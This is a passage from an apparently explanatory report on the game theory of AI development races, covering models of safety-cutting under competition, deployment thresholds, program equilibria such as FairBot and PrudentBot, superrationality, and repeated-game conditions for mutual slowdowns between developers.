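In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the no-information case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now publish test results for each new model and estimate one another's leads in months, which is much closer to the public-information case, although they still keep some models to themselves. If the American companies are within a few months of each other, as Amodei estimates, they are in the range where public information does the most harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

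### If luck helps to decide the winner

The 2013 model assumes that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between two states in which luck also matters. A higher score only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a number they call *decisiveness*. A state with a lead of 0.2 in the score wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20. As decisiveness rises without limit, their model turns into the 2013 one.

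More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. With the main set of numbers, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, close rivals have less reason to cut corners, since doing so no longer guarantees a win. With private information, weak states don't know how far behind they are, so they keep cutting safety and sometimes win by luck. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information.

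Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that buildup. But information can also start a race, as it did when the launch of the satellite Sputnik revealed a small Soviet lead and set off the space race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting a rival to race. These cases illustrate the model but are weak evidence for it, because there is only one for each combination of secrecy and gap.

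Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the United States spent heavily to build one quickly. If AI follows the same path, openness could reduce the risk early on and increase it near the end. That conclusion applies to developers who can't make agreements. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), when developers can slow down in response to each other, hidden capabilities make mutual slowing harder to sustain.

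### If developers can wait

Each developer in the 2013 model makes one decision, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states choose in every period whether to wait or deploy some version of the technology. Each state's knowledge grows at random intervals, so a state that is behind may catch up. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a catastrophe, because the state understands it least. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger.

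A simplified calculation shows when a laggard will gamble. Suppose a catastrophe would do it a harm of 1, and losing the race would do it a harm of e, its enmity. If it waits, it is certain to lose. If it deploys now, it has an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 39% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing. Its expected harm from deploying is 0.11 + 0.5e, which is less than e if enmity is above 0.22. If it had only a 4% chance of winning and the same risk of catastrophe, enmity would have to be above 0.73. A laggard that is very far behind therefore tends to give up, while one with a reasonable chance of winning may take a reckless risk. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a catastrophe.

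This can reverse the 2013 result that a close race is the most dangerous. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, a state that catches up understands the technology better, so it can match the laggard's best technology with a 1% risk of catastrophe instead of 11%, and it has a good chance of winning later if it waits. A tie is therefore safer than a gap when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, but a gap is safer, as in the 2013 model, when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a laboratory game in which being behind also led players to make unsafe moves.

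If a laggard might gamble, the leader has a reason to offer it something for staying out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with countries that agree not to build the bomb. In the AI version, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

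The deal may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. A leader three or more discoveries ahead would also rather race, because it will probably win without sharing anything. They can agree only when the gap is exactly two discoveries.

Stafford and Trager argue that a leader can get a laggard to stay out of the race by sharing technology, but not by paying it money. A leader that paid would keep getting further ahead until it had no reason to go on paying. The laggard could foresee this and would refuse. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also show that the deal can survive some cheating that neither side can detect.

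The nuclear precedent is encouraging, since about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge that military alliances also helped. But their deal guarantees that the leader will reach the most powerful AI first. If Salib is right that China won't accept permanent second place, the deal would have to offer China more than a steady supply of older technology.

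### If second place is worth having

The race is at its most dangerous when the winner gets nearly everything, and the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows what this does to the timing of a release. A developer there compares being first to deploy AGI with being second. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, K the cost of deploying it, s the chance that it is safe, C the harm from a catastrophe, and z the share of the prize that goes to second place. Being first is better than being second once V reaches

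K/((1 − 2z)s).

Being first is better than having no AGI at all only once V reaches

(K + (1 − s)C)/((1 − z)s).

With K = 1, s = 80%, C = 20 and z = 10%, these thresholds are 1.6 and 6.9. Suppose V is 3. Deploying first gives a developer −2.84, but being second gives it −3.76. So it deploys for fear that its rival will, even though V is less than half the value that would justify the risk. The paper calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling C raises the upper threshold to 12.5 and leaves the lower one at 1.6.

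A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's will deploy even sooner. If second place is worth nothing and the other numbers stay the same, a developer that thinks its AGI is five percentage points safer than its rival's will deploy no matter how little the AGI is worth. The more it fears a catastrophe, the smaller this difference needs to be.

The lower threshold does not depend on C because it is based on the assumption that someone is about to deploy. In the model, safety improves with time, so both developers would gain if both waited.

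Sharing the prize would narrow the region. With the numbers above, the region would disappear if second place were worth about 44% of the total, close to an even split. In the 2013 model, sharing the prize lowers enmity, and as enmity approaches zero, every developer takes full precautions. Roussel and colleagues find that states are more willing to pause when the winner's advantage is smaller. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the prize is smaller than developers think. If so, developers are cutting safety for a smaller gain than they expect.

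Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize. In the paper's scenario, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. They race from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the research share for all three, it would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 4%.

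The companies go too fast because they want the prize and because each counts only its own share of the harm it might cause. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but the result depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. However, Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The percentages therefore reflect how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, rather than a measurement of actual competition.

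In Gan's model, as in most cases of the 2013 model, adding companies makes each of them race harder. Openness has a different effect in Gan's model because companies share their discoveries, not just the news of who is ahead. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could gain a lead by hurrying, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan notes that real companies publish late, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

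A losing developer may still run risky tests, a danger that the winner-takes-all assumption also leaves out. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Each state's own precautions then cover a smaller part of the total risk, so each has less reason to take them.

### If safety costs little speed

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety reduces a developer's speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only a fraction k of a unit, the same derivation would give the leader a safety level of Δ/(ke). In the worked example, where the leader cut its safety to 0.25, it could take every precaution if k were a quarter. If precautions didn't slow developers at all, competition would give them no reason to cut safety. How much competition harms safety therefore depends on the precaution. Delaying a release slows a developer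 a lot, while a test that runs alongside other work may barely slow it.

Making safety easier to achieve can still increase the overall danger. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, neither state needs to deploy its most powerful technology while the risk of doing so is above about 20%. If researchers lower that risk to just under 17%, both states deploy it at every stage of the race, and the overall danger rises. Lowering the risk further reduces the danger, because both states are already deploying the technology. Safety research is also less likely to increase the danger between bitter enemies, because they are more likely to deploy the technology anyway.

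Safety research can also speed up the race directly. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) starts from the two deployment thresholds above and adds a matchmaker, an independent body that arranges for developers to share computing power and data. The matchmaker charges a fee for each deal, equal to the expected harm from the faster progress the deal causes, and spends the money on alignment research. As AI becomes safer, the upper threshold falls until the suicide region closes. The scheme tries to make AGI safe before the fear of being second leads someone to deploy it, rather than making developers wait for a more valuable AGI.

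That is a demanding goal, because with the numbers used above, the region closes only when the risk of catastrophe falls from 20% to about 0.6%. If alignment research starts out slow, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by only about 30%. If too much of the research also makes AI more capable, no number of deals is enough, because the matchmaker speeds up the race faster than it makes AI safe. Kapelko admits there is no agreed way to tell which research can be funded without causing this problem.

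More safety research may not be enough, even if none of it improves capabilities. In Gan's model, companies that race normally spend 5% of their computing power on safety. Making all of them spend 25% lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, still far above the 4% under a common limit on research. Gan therefore expects the White House accord to do little to slow the race, because it leaves each company with as much to gain from going faster as before. But a limit on speed works in this model only because researchers learn about safety in the extra time. If they learned nothing, a slower race could be more dangerous, since the companies would spend longer running systems they didn't know how to control.

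## Unconditional cooperators and strategies that respond to the opponent

In a stag hunt, a developer should hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same, so it needs some idea of how the rival makes decisions. Researchers who study games between computer programs have names for the simplest strategies. *CooperateBot* always cooperates and *DefectBot* always defects, regardless of what the opponent will do. A *conditional cooperator* cooperates only with opponents that cooperate in return, or that it can show will do so.

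A company that stopped training new models and wouldn't resume even if every rival sped up would be a CooperateBot. With the payoffs in the first table above, CooperateBot's opponent gets 6 by holding back and 7 by racing, so it races and leaves CooperateBot with 3. DefectBot's opponent gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing, so it races too. A self-interested rival in a prisoner's dilemma therefore races against both, and CooperateBot gets nothing in return for its restraint.

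CooperateBot does much better in a stag hunt. At a 20% risk of catastrophe in the LessWrong model, an opponent that knows it is facing CooperateBot does best by holding back, and both get 0. If it faces DefectBot instead, a sensible opponent builds, and both get −1.80.

CooperateBot can still do badly if its rival thinks the risk is low enough to build anyway. By its own 20% estimate of the risk, CooperateBot then gets −2.60, but it would have got −1.80 if it had built too.

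### Cooperate-bot reasoning

"Cooperate-bot reasoning" can mean an argument for playing like CooperateBot or a complaint about people who do. The argument is that a developer should hold back whatever others do. Alexander (2026) describes and opposes this view in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and its supporters hold that a company worried about alignment must stop even if it expects others to keep racing. Mowshowitz (2026) defends much of this position in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

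Part of that case is moral, and a later section deals with it. But holding back regardless of what others do can also be in a developer's own interest. In the harmony game described earlier, CooperateBot's policy is a best response to every opponent. Another post, *Pause from Behind*, argues from a two-player model that the developer in second place should pause if it wants to survive, a strategy it also calls "Losing Heroically".

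The objection to CooperateBot is that it rewards defection. Its rival gains 1 by racing (7 instead of 6), while the rival of a reliable conditional cooperator loses 1 by racing (5 instead of 6). A developer that will hold back whatever its rival does cannot use its own choice to make restraint worthwhile for that rival.

A related complaint is that slowing down could help the least careful developers. Anthropic warned in 2026, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". The discussion of *Why I Think Pause Is Impossible* raises the worry that a pause encourages defectors who are "adversely selected for recklessness", because the developers most willing to carry on are the ones who care least about safety.

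The complaint that CooperateBot rewards racing is strongest when the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the rival would have responded to conditional cooperation. In a stag hunt, a rival gains nothing by racing against CooperateBot. A DefectBot would have raced anyway, so CooperateBot's restraint hurts CooperateBot but doesn't encourage the rival. The worry about reckless developers applies regardless of the type of game or whether the rival responds to conditions, but only if those developers are close enough behind to take the lead during the pause.

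Many supporters of a lone pause don't want the company to act as a CooperateBot, which cooperates unconditionally. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends limited or conditional pauses, in which a company stops training first and resumes if nobody follows. Like tit-for-tat, this strategy requires time for the others to respond. When players move only once, they can make their cooperation conditional only by knowing in advance how their opponents will decide.

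### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players have that knowledge. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, explain it with two players, Alice and Bob. Each writes a computer program that chooses for them whether to cooperate, and each program can read the other's source code before it decides.

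Suppose Alice and Bob both submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The programs match, so they cooperate, and with the payoffs above Alice and Bob get 6 each. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 5. As *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) explains, neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so this is a *program equilibrium*, meaning an equilibrium in the choice of programs.

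Alice's choice of program affects what Bob's program does, because Bob's program reads hers. Defecting would still be better for her if Bob's action were fixed, but in this game it isn't. The result therefore doesn't require goodwill or an unusual theory of rationality.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program that looks for an exact copy *CliqueBot*. It is very fragile, because adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). A company would have the same problem if it counted a rival's pause only when the rival's terms matched its own word for word.

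A program could instead simulate its opponent by running its code. But if both programs do this, neither ever finishes, because each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on. Oesterheld's program, *ϵGroundedFairBot*, avoids this problem by cooperating with a small probability, such as 1%, without running a simulation. The rest of the time, it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation in the chain has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 100 simulations on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy it.

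This program loses very little against DefectBot. It cooperates by mistake 1% of the time, so it gets 4.98 on average instead of 5. DefectBot gets 5.02, which is less than the 6 it could have got by cooperating.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues use proof instead of simulation. Their program *FairBot* cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, which can express facts about programs as facts about numbers. As long as those axioms don't prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

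FairBot defects against DefectBot, because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since the proof is trivial. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem possible.

They always cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The proof relies on Löb's theorem. The logician Martin Löb showed that when a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove the statement "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X.

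A consistent system of this kind can't prove, for every one of its statements, that if the statement has a proof, it is true. If it could, it would prove its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof only when it can already prove the statement itself.

Now let X be "both FairBots cooperate". If X has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. So "if X has a proof, then X is true" can be proved from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof. The FairBots find it and cooperate.

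We can see why the theorem holds in this case by using a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate."

1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has a proof.
2. Combining this with S, the system can prove that both FairBots cooperate.
3. The FairBots find this second proof, so both cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. But that is what S states, so these steps are themselves a proof of S.
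5. Since S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate.

Neither FairBot has to assume that the other will cooperate. There is no similar argument for mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when it fails to find a proof that the other will cooperate.

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. A real computer can't search through infinitely many proofs, but it can check every proof up to a certain length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* provides a version of Löb's theorem for programs with this limit. The search could still take too long to be practical.

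*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, December 2026) describes a new program that addresses an odd feature of FairBot. If arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. The new program looks for a reason to cooperate and a reason to defect at the same time, and acts on the first one it finds. It cooperates with itself, defects against DefectBot and, like FairBot, cooperates with CooperateBot.

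### Why PrudentBot takes advantage of CooperateBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 6, when it could have got 7 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. Their *PrudentBot* adds a second test, cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests. In effect, the second test checks whether the opponent ever withholds cooperation.

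PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms for this test. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it has to show that FairBot won't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If arithmetic were inconsistent, there would be such a proof. PrudentBot therefore has to assume that arithmetic is consistent, which can't be proved from the axioms of arithmetic alone.

Here is what the program in each row gets against the program in each column:

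| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CliqueBot | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| FairBot | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| PrudentBot | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program here, except against CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its own copies. But no program is best against every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a *TrollBot* that cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot gets 6 and PrudentBot gets 5. The researchers don't expect anyone to run into a TrollBot in practice.

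Taking advantage of an opponent that always cooperates may sound like bad behaviour. Barasz and colleagues respond with a deliberately silly example in which someone with a cold is deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

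A footnote in the paper gives two exceptions. If the virus could predict and respond to its host's behaviour, negotiating with it might make sense. And if someone cared as much about viruses as about healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

The second exception matters for AI. A developer that cares about its rival's payoff as much as its own shouldn't copy PrudentBot, because racing against a restrained rival lowers their combined payoff. A selfish developer shouldn't copy PrudentBot in a stag hunt either, because building against CooperateBot would leave the developer worse off than holding back.

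In a prisoner's dilemma, though, the possibility of meeting a PrudentBot is a good reason not to be a CooperateBot, because switching to FairBot would raise a player's payoff against PrudentBot from 3 to 6. Most conditional cooperators don't provide this incentive. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists five programs that can sustain cooperation with themselves, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Of the five, only PrudentBot and the program that looks for exact copies defect against CooperateBot.

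That leniency could make cooperation unstable over time. When LaVictoire, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, announced it on LessWrong, a commenter imagined a population of FairBots that slowly changes at random. Exploitable programs do just as well as FairBots there, so they can spread until DefectBots arrive to exploit them, and the population ends up defecting. The commenter thought starting with PrudentBots wouldn't help, since they can change into FairBots and don't punish most exploitable programs.

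### Superrationality

Players who can't read each other's code may still predict each other if they think alike. J. V. Howard set out the argument in 1988, in a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote. Two good students given the same sum will get the same answer. Similarly, two rational players who know that they are in the same situation and reason similarly can each conclude that the other will make the same choice. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then possible, and cooperation is better. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this *superrationality*.

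The argument requires that the players reason alike about this particular decision, that each knows this, and that each knows the other knows it. If Developer 1 thinks that Developer 2 has never considered the argument, Developer 1 has no reason to expect Developer 2 to follow it.

Holding back can be the better choice if the players are very similar, even if they aren't perfect copies. Let a be the chance that the rival holds back if the developer does, and b the chance that it holds back if the developer races. With the payoffs from the first table, the developer gets 3 + 3a on average by holding back and 5 + 2b by racing. If a is 90% and b is 10%, holding back is better, by 5.7 to 5.2. If a is 70% and b is 30%, racing is better, by 5.6 to 5.1. The two are equal at 80% and 20%, so holding back is better only if the rival's choice matches the developer's more than four times out of five.

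A developer that expects most rivals to race would find this hard to believe. Even if racing made it certain that the rival would race too (b = 0), holding back would be better only if it made the rival more than 67% likely to hold back too. In the stag hunt at a 20% risk, holding back is better even if the choices aren't linked, as long as the rival is more than 44% likely to hold back.

Not everyone accepts that a developer should count this kind of link. Under *causal decision theory*, people should choose according to what their actions cause. The theory's defenders point out that Developer 1's restraint doesn't cause Developer 2's, even if the two are correlated, and that Developer 1 gets more by racing whatever Developer 2 does. Under a rival theory, *evidential decision theory*, people should choose the action they would be happiest to learn they had taken. For someone playing against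 a near-copy, learning that they have cooperated is good news, because it means the copy has probably cooperated too.

Another reply comes from *logical decision theory*, which holds that a player should choose as if it were settling the answer that its way of reasoning gives wherever it is used. Two working calculators of the same design must give the same answer to 17 × 23, even though neither causes the other's answer. On this view, Developer 1 likewise can't race while an exact copy holds back, so the comparison shouldn't include that outcome. The causal theorist can answer that, given what the copy actually did, Developer 1 would still have got more by racing.

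Philosophers have argued about this since Robert Nozick drew attention to a similar case in 1969, and Conitzer and Oesterheld treat it as unsettled. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* does not take up the question. It claims that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma, but a footnote limits this claim to games played once and sets aside functional decision theory, a type of logical decision theory.

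### A promise to share the future

Some people on internet forums have used logical decision theory to argue that AI companies should slow down. In one version, Alice and Bob each run a company, and each wants superintelligence to shape the future according to their own values. Each adopts a policy that if they win, their AI will give part of the future to their rival's values, but only if the rival would have done the same for them and slowed down beforehand. Alice might fool Bob about her intentions today, but the argument goes that she couldn't fool a superintelligence that examined her behaviour later. So if she wants a share of the future if Bob wins, she really has to slow down.

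This argument requires Alice and Bob each to be confident that the other will follow the policy, and that a future AI will be able to tell whether they would have followed it. They don't need to think alike in general.

Suppose the winner's AI is 80% likely to be safe if both slow down and 60% likely if one races, and that a lone racer wins 75% of the time. If Alice and Bob both slow down and the winner shares the future equally, each can expect 0.8 × ½ = 0.40 of the future. If Alice races alone and keeps whatever she wins, she can expect 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, even though Bob gives her nothing when he wins. So she is still tempted to race. The promise to share doesn't help here, because slowing down without it would also be worth 0.8 × ½ = 0.40 to each.

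The promise does help if half the future is worth more than half as much as all of it. If Alice thinks half is 90% as good as the whole, slowing down and sharing is worth 0.72 to her, while racing alone is still worth 0.45. Valuing half that highly seems plausible for someone who mainly wants to live a long and pleasant life, but less so for someone who wants as much of the future as possible to reflect their values.

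Even then, Alice needs a reason to expect Bob to keep his side of the bargain, because he gains nothing by sharing once he has won. The plan relies on Bob being someone who would share anyway, and on both of them expecting this particular bargain. If Bob expects Alice to race or to give him nothing, he will race too. The leaders of AI companies are probably used to hearing clever reasons to trust a competitor, and may suspect a trick. Some may also dislike their rivals so much that they would rather gamble on winning everything than share. A leader who is sure that their own AI will be safe at any speed would expect to gain little from anyone slowing down.

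### How far companies resemble these players

Barasz and colleagues think that governments and companies may resemble the programs they study more than individual people do, but they don't think the results apply straightforwardly to organisations. They point out that their setup is artificial, mainly because the programs can read each other's code with perfect reliability.

A rival can't predict a company's choices by reading source code, because they depend on its leaders, board, investors and staff, and on how much money it has left. Published policies and audits cover only part of this. An outside auditor can check whether a company tests its models as promised, but probably can't tell how its board would vote if a competitor were two months ahead. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to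 building AGI first. This is a conditional rule, but OpenAI decides which projects qualify, so a rival can't tell from the text whether OpenAI would help it if it slowed down.

A company can also change its policy after its rivals have read it. Alice's program can't do that, which is why Bob's program can rely on what it reads. Signing a contract would bring a company closer to that kind of commitment. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value every dollar spent on global warming at 2, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If each spends its money on its own town, each gets 30,000 units of value. If both spend it on global warming, each gets 40,000. But a fund that cleans up its own town while the other spends on global warming gets 50,000, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The funds could solve it by each making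 a donation to global warming that takes effect only if the other donates too. AI companies could in principle do the same with a pause, though some of them worry that agreements with competitors would cause antitrust problems.

Companies can't currently be sure what their rivals are doing. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to check that rivals had slowed down, so that nobody could use a joint slowdown to "jump ahead in secret", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Such checks would show whether a rival was training a model, which is easier to establish than how it makes decisions. This would be enough for a developer in a stag hunt, which only needs to know that its rival is holding back, but it wouldn't let a developer run PrudentBot's second test, because a company that has paused unconditionally looks the same from outside as one that would start again if someone else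 raced.

Checks could support cooperation even if they are sometimes wrong. If a rival holds back when it thinks the developer is holding back and races otherwise, the calculation is the same as for superrationality. With the payoffs in the first table, the developer does better by holding back if the rival judges it correctly more than 80% of the time. But here the developer's restraint causes the rival's, through what the rival observes, so even a causal decision theorist would agree that the developer should hold back.

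There is less reason to think that companies' choices are linked because they reason alike. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training within a few months of each other in 2026, but they may have been reacting to the same dangers, or one may have influenced the other. Their leaders differ in how much risk they accept, how dangerous they think AI is and how much they trust one another. A leader who finds the argument for superrationality convincing can apply it only to rivals who are also likely to have found it convincing, and such rivals may not exist.

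Doubts about a rival's rationality can alone prevent cooperation. In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes a model of companies that are unsure whether their rivals are rational. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to keep racing forever.

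Companies may also be bad at following conditional strategies. Irving argues that persuading a company to promise a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier than persuading it simply to pause. A conditional promise requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies rarely do. If he is right, a company that set out to be a FairBot might end up as a DefectBot, because it would always find a reason to doubt that its rivals had slowed down. CooperateBot's policy is at least easy to carry out.

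Letting rivals see more also has drawbacks. DiGiovanni, a researcher who studies cooperation between AI systems, writes that transparency makes some good equilibria possible, but that he and his colleagues are unsure whether a little more of it would help overall. It could hurt if it reveals capabilities. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers who knew each other's capabilities often cut safety to stay ahead. FairBot's choice depends only on whether its opponent will cooperate, not on how capable the opponent is. An inspector who confirmed that a company had stopped training, without revealing how good its models were, would give rivals much of the information they need to cooperate and less of the kind that leads them to cut safety.

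## When mutual slowing can hold without an enforcer

Rivals that can't sign a binding contract or read each other's code may still cooperate if they expect to face each other again, because if one developer races now, its rival may respond by racing later. Game theorists study this with *repeated games*, in which the same players face the same payoffs each round and remember earlier rounds. In an AI race, each new generation of models could be one round.

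### Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and the weight on the future

*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until its opponent defects once, then defects forever. Tit-for-tat became famous in the early 1980s, when it won two tournaments between computer programs held by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, it came only fourteenth out of fifty in the later tournament that most closely copied Axelrod's.

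Whether either strategy can sustain cooperation depends on the *weight on the future*, δ, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Suppose both players use grim trigger. A player that keeps cooperating gets R in every round. One that defects gets T once and P in every later round. Averaged over all rounds, with later rounds counting for less, cooperating is worth R and defecting is worth (1 − δ)T + δP. Cooperating is at least as good when

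δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the payoffs in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* are T = 0.50, R = 0 and P = −0.45, so the required weight is 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. With the payoffs of 7, 6 and 5 from the report's first table, it is exactly 0.5.

Two tit-for-tat players must also resist the temptation to defect in every other round. This requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), or 0.36 at the 5% risk, so the threshold of 0.53 is still the stricter one.

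Players who value the future enough can sustain cooperation, but they won't necessarily do so. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither can gain by cooperating, however much it values the future.

Mistakes can also undermine cooperation. If each tit-for-tat player makes the wrong move 1% of the time, a single slip sets off a long series of alternating defections. Over a long game, the two do no better than players who choose at random. With the first table's payoffs, they average 5.25 per round instead of the 6 they would get by always cooperating. Grim trigger does worse, since one slip ends cooperation for good. The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. With these payoffs, a formula in the encyclopedia implies that a player can forgive half of them before a less generous opponent could take advantage. A developer that can't tell a rival's routine model update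 from a broken promise would need some leniency of this kind.

In a stag hunt, the players may be able to cooperate without repeated play. If one moves first and the other sees its move, the second does best by matching it, so the first can safely cooperate. Moving in turn doesn't help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because the second player would still defect.

### Where the threat of retaliation fails

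If both players know that round 20 is the last, they will defect in it because neither can be punished afterward. Restraint in round 19 then can't earn restraint in round 20, so they defect in round 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An AI race could have a last round if one developer's system became able to stop all the others.

Cooperation is easier to sustain because nobody knows which round will be the last. The weight δ then includes the chance that there will be another round. For developers that are otherwise perfectly patient, a threshold of 0.53 means that the race must be at least 53% likely to continue. But if both can foresee a generation of models at which the chance will fall below that level and stay there, each expects the other to race at that point, and cooperation unravels backwards. This unravelling requires each to be certain of how the other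 reasons. Even a slight chance that the rival is a conditional cooperator can make it worth cooperating for much of the game.

Slow detection gives a cheater several rounds of the temptation payoff before the punishment starts. A head start can also weaken the punishment itself. In the 5% example, when both developers build, each wins half the time. If a cheater's head start lets it win 60% of the time, its payoff from the race that follows rises from −0.45 to −0.26. If it would win more than about 74% of the time, it would rather race than return to mutual restraint, so the threat of a race no longer deters it.

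| Situation | Required weight on the future |
|---|---|
| Rival responds after one round | 0.53 |
| Rival responds after two rounds | 0.73 |
| Rival responds after four rounds | 0.85 |
| Rival responds after one round, but the cheater then wins 60% of the time | 0.66 |
| Rival responds after one round, but the cheater then wins 70% of the time | 0.88 |
| Rival responds after one round, but the cheater then wins 74% of the time | No weight is enough |

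A defection may also go undetected. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyses an arrangement in which everyone cooperates until an alarm goes off, then defects from then on. If each defection has only a 50% chance of setting off the alarm, the required weight in the 5% example rises to 0.69. If the chance is 20%, it rises to 0.85. More elaborate schemes based on public information are no better at sustaining full cooperation if the others can't push a cheater's payoff below P. The analysis leaves out false alarms, which would make cooperation harder to sustain.

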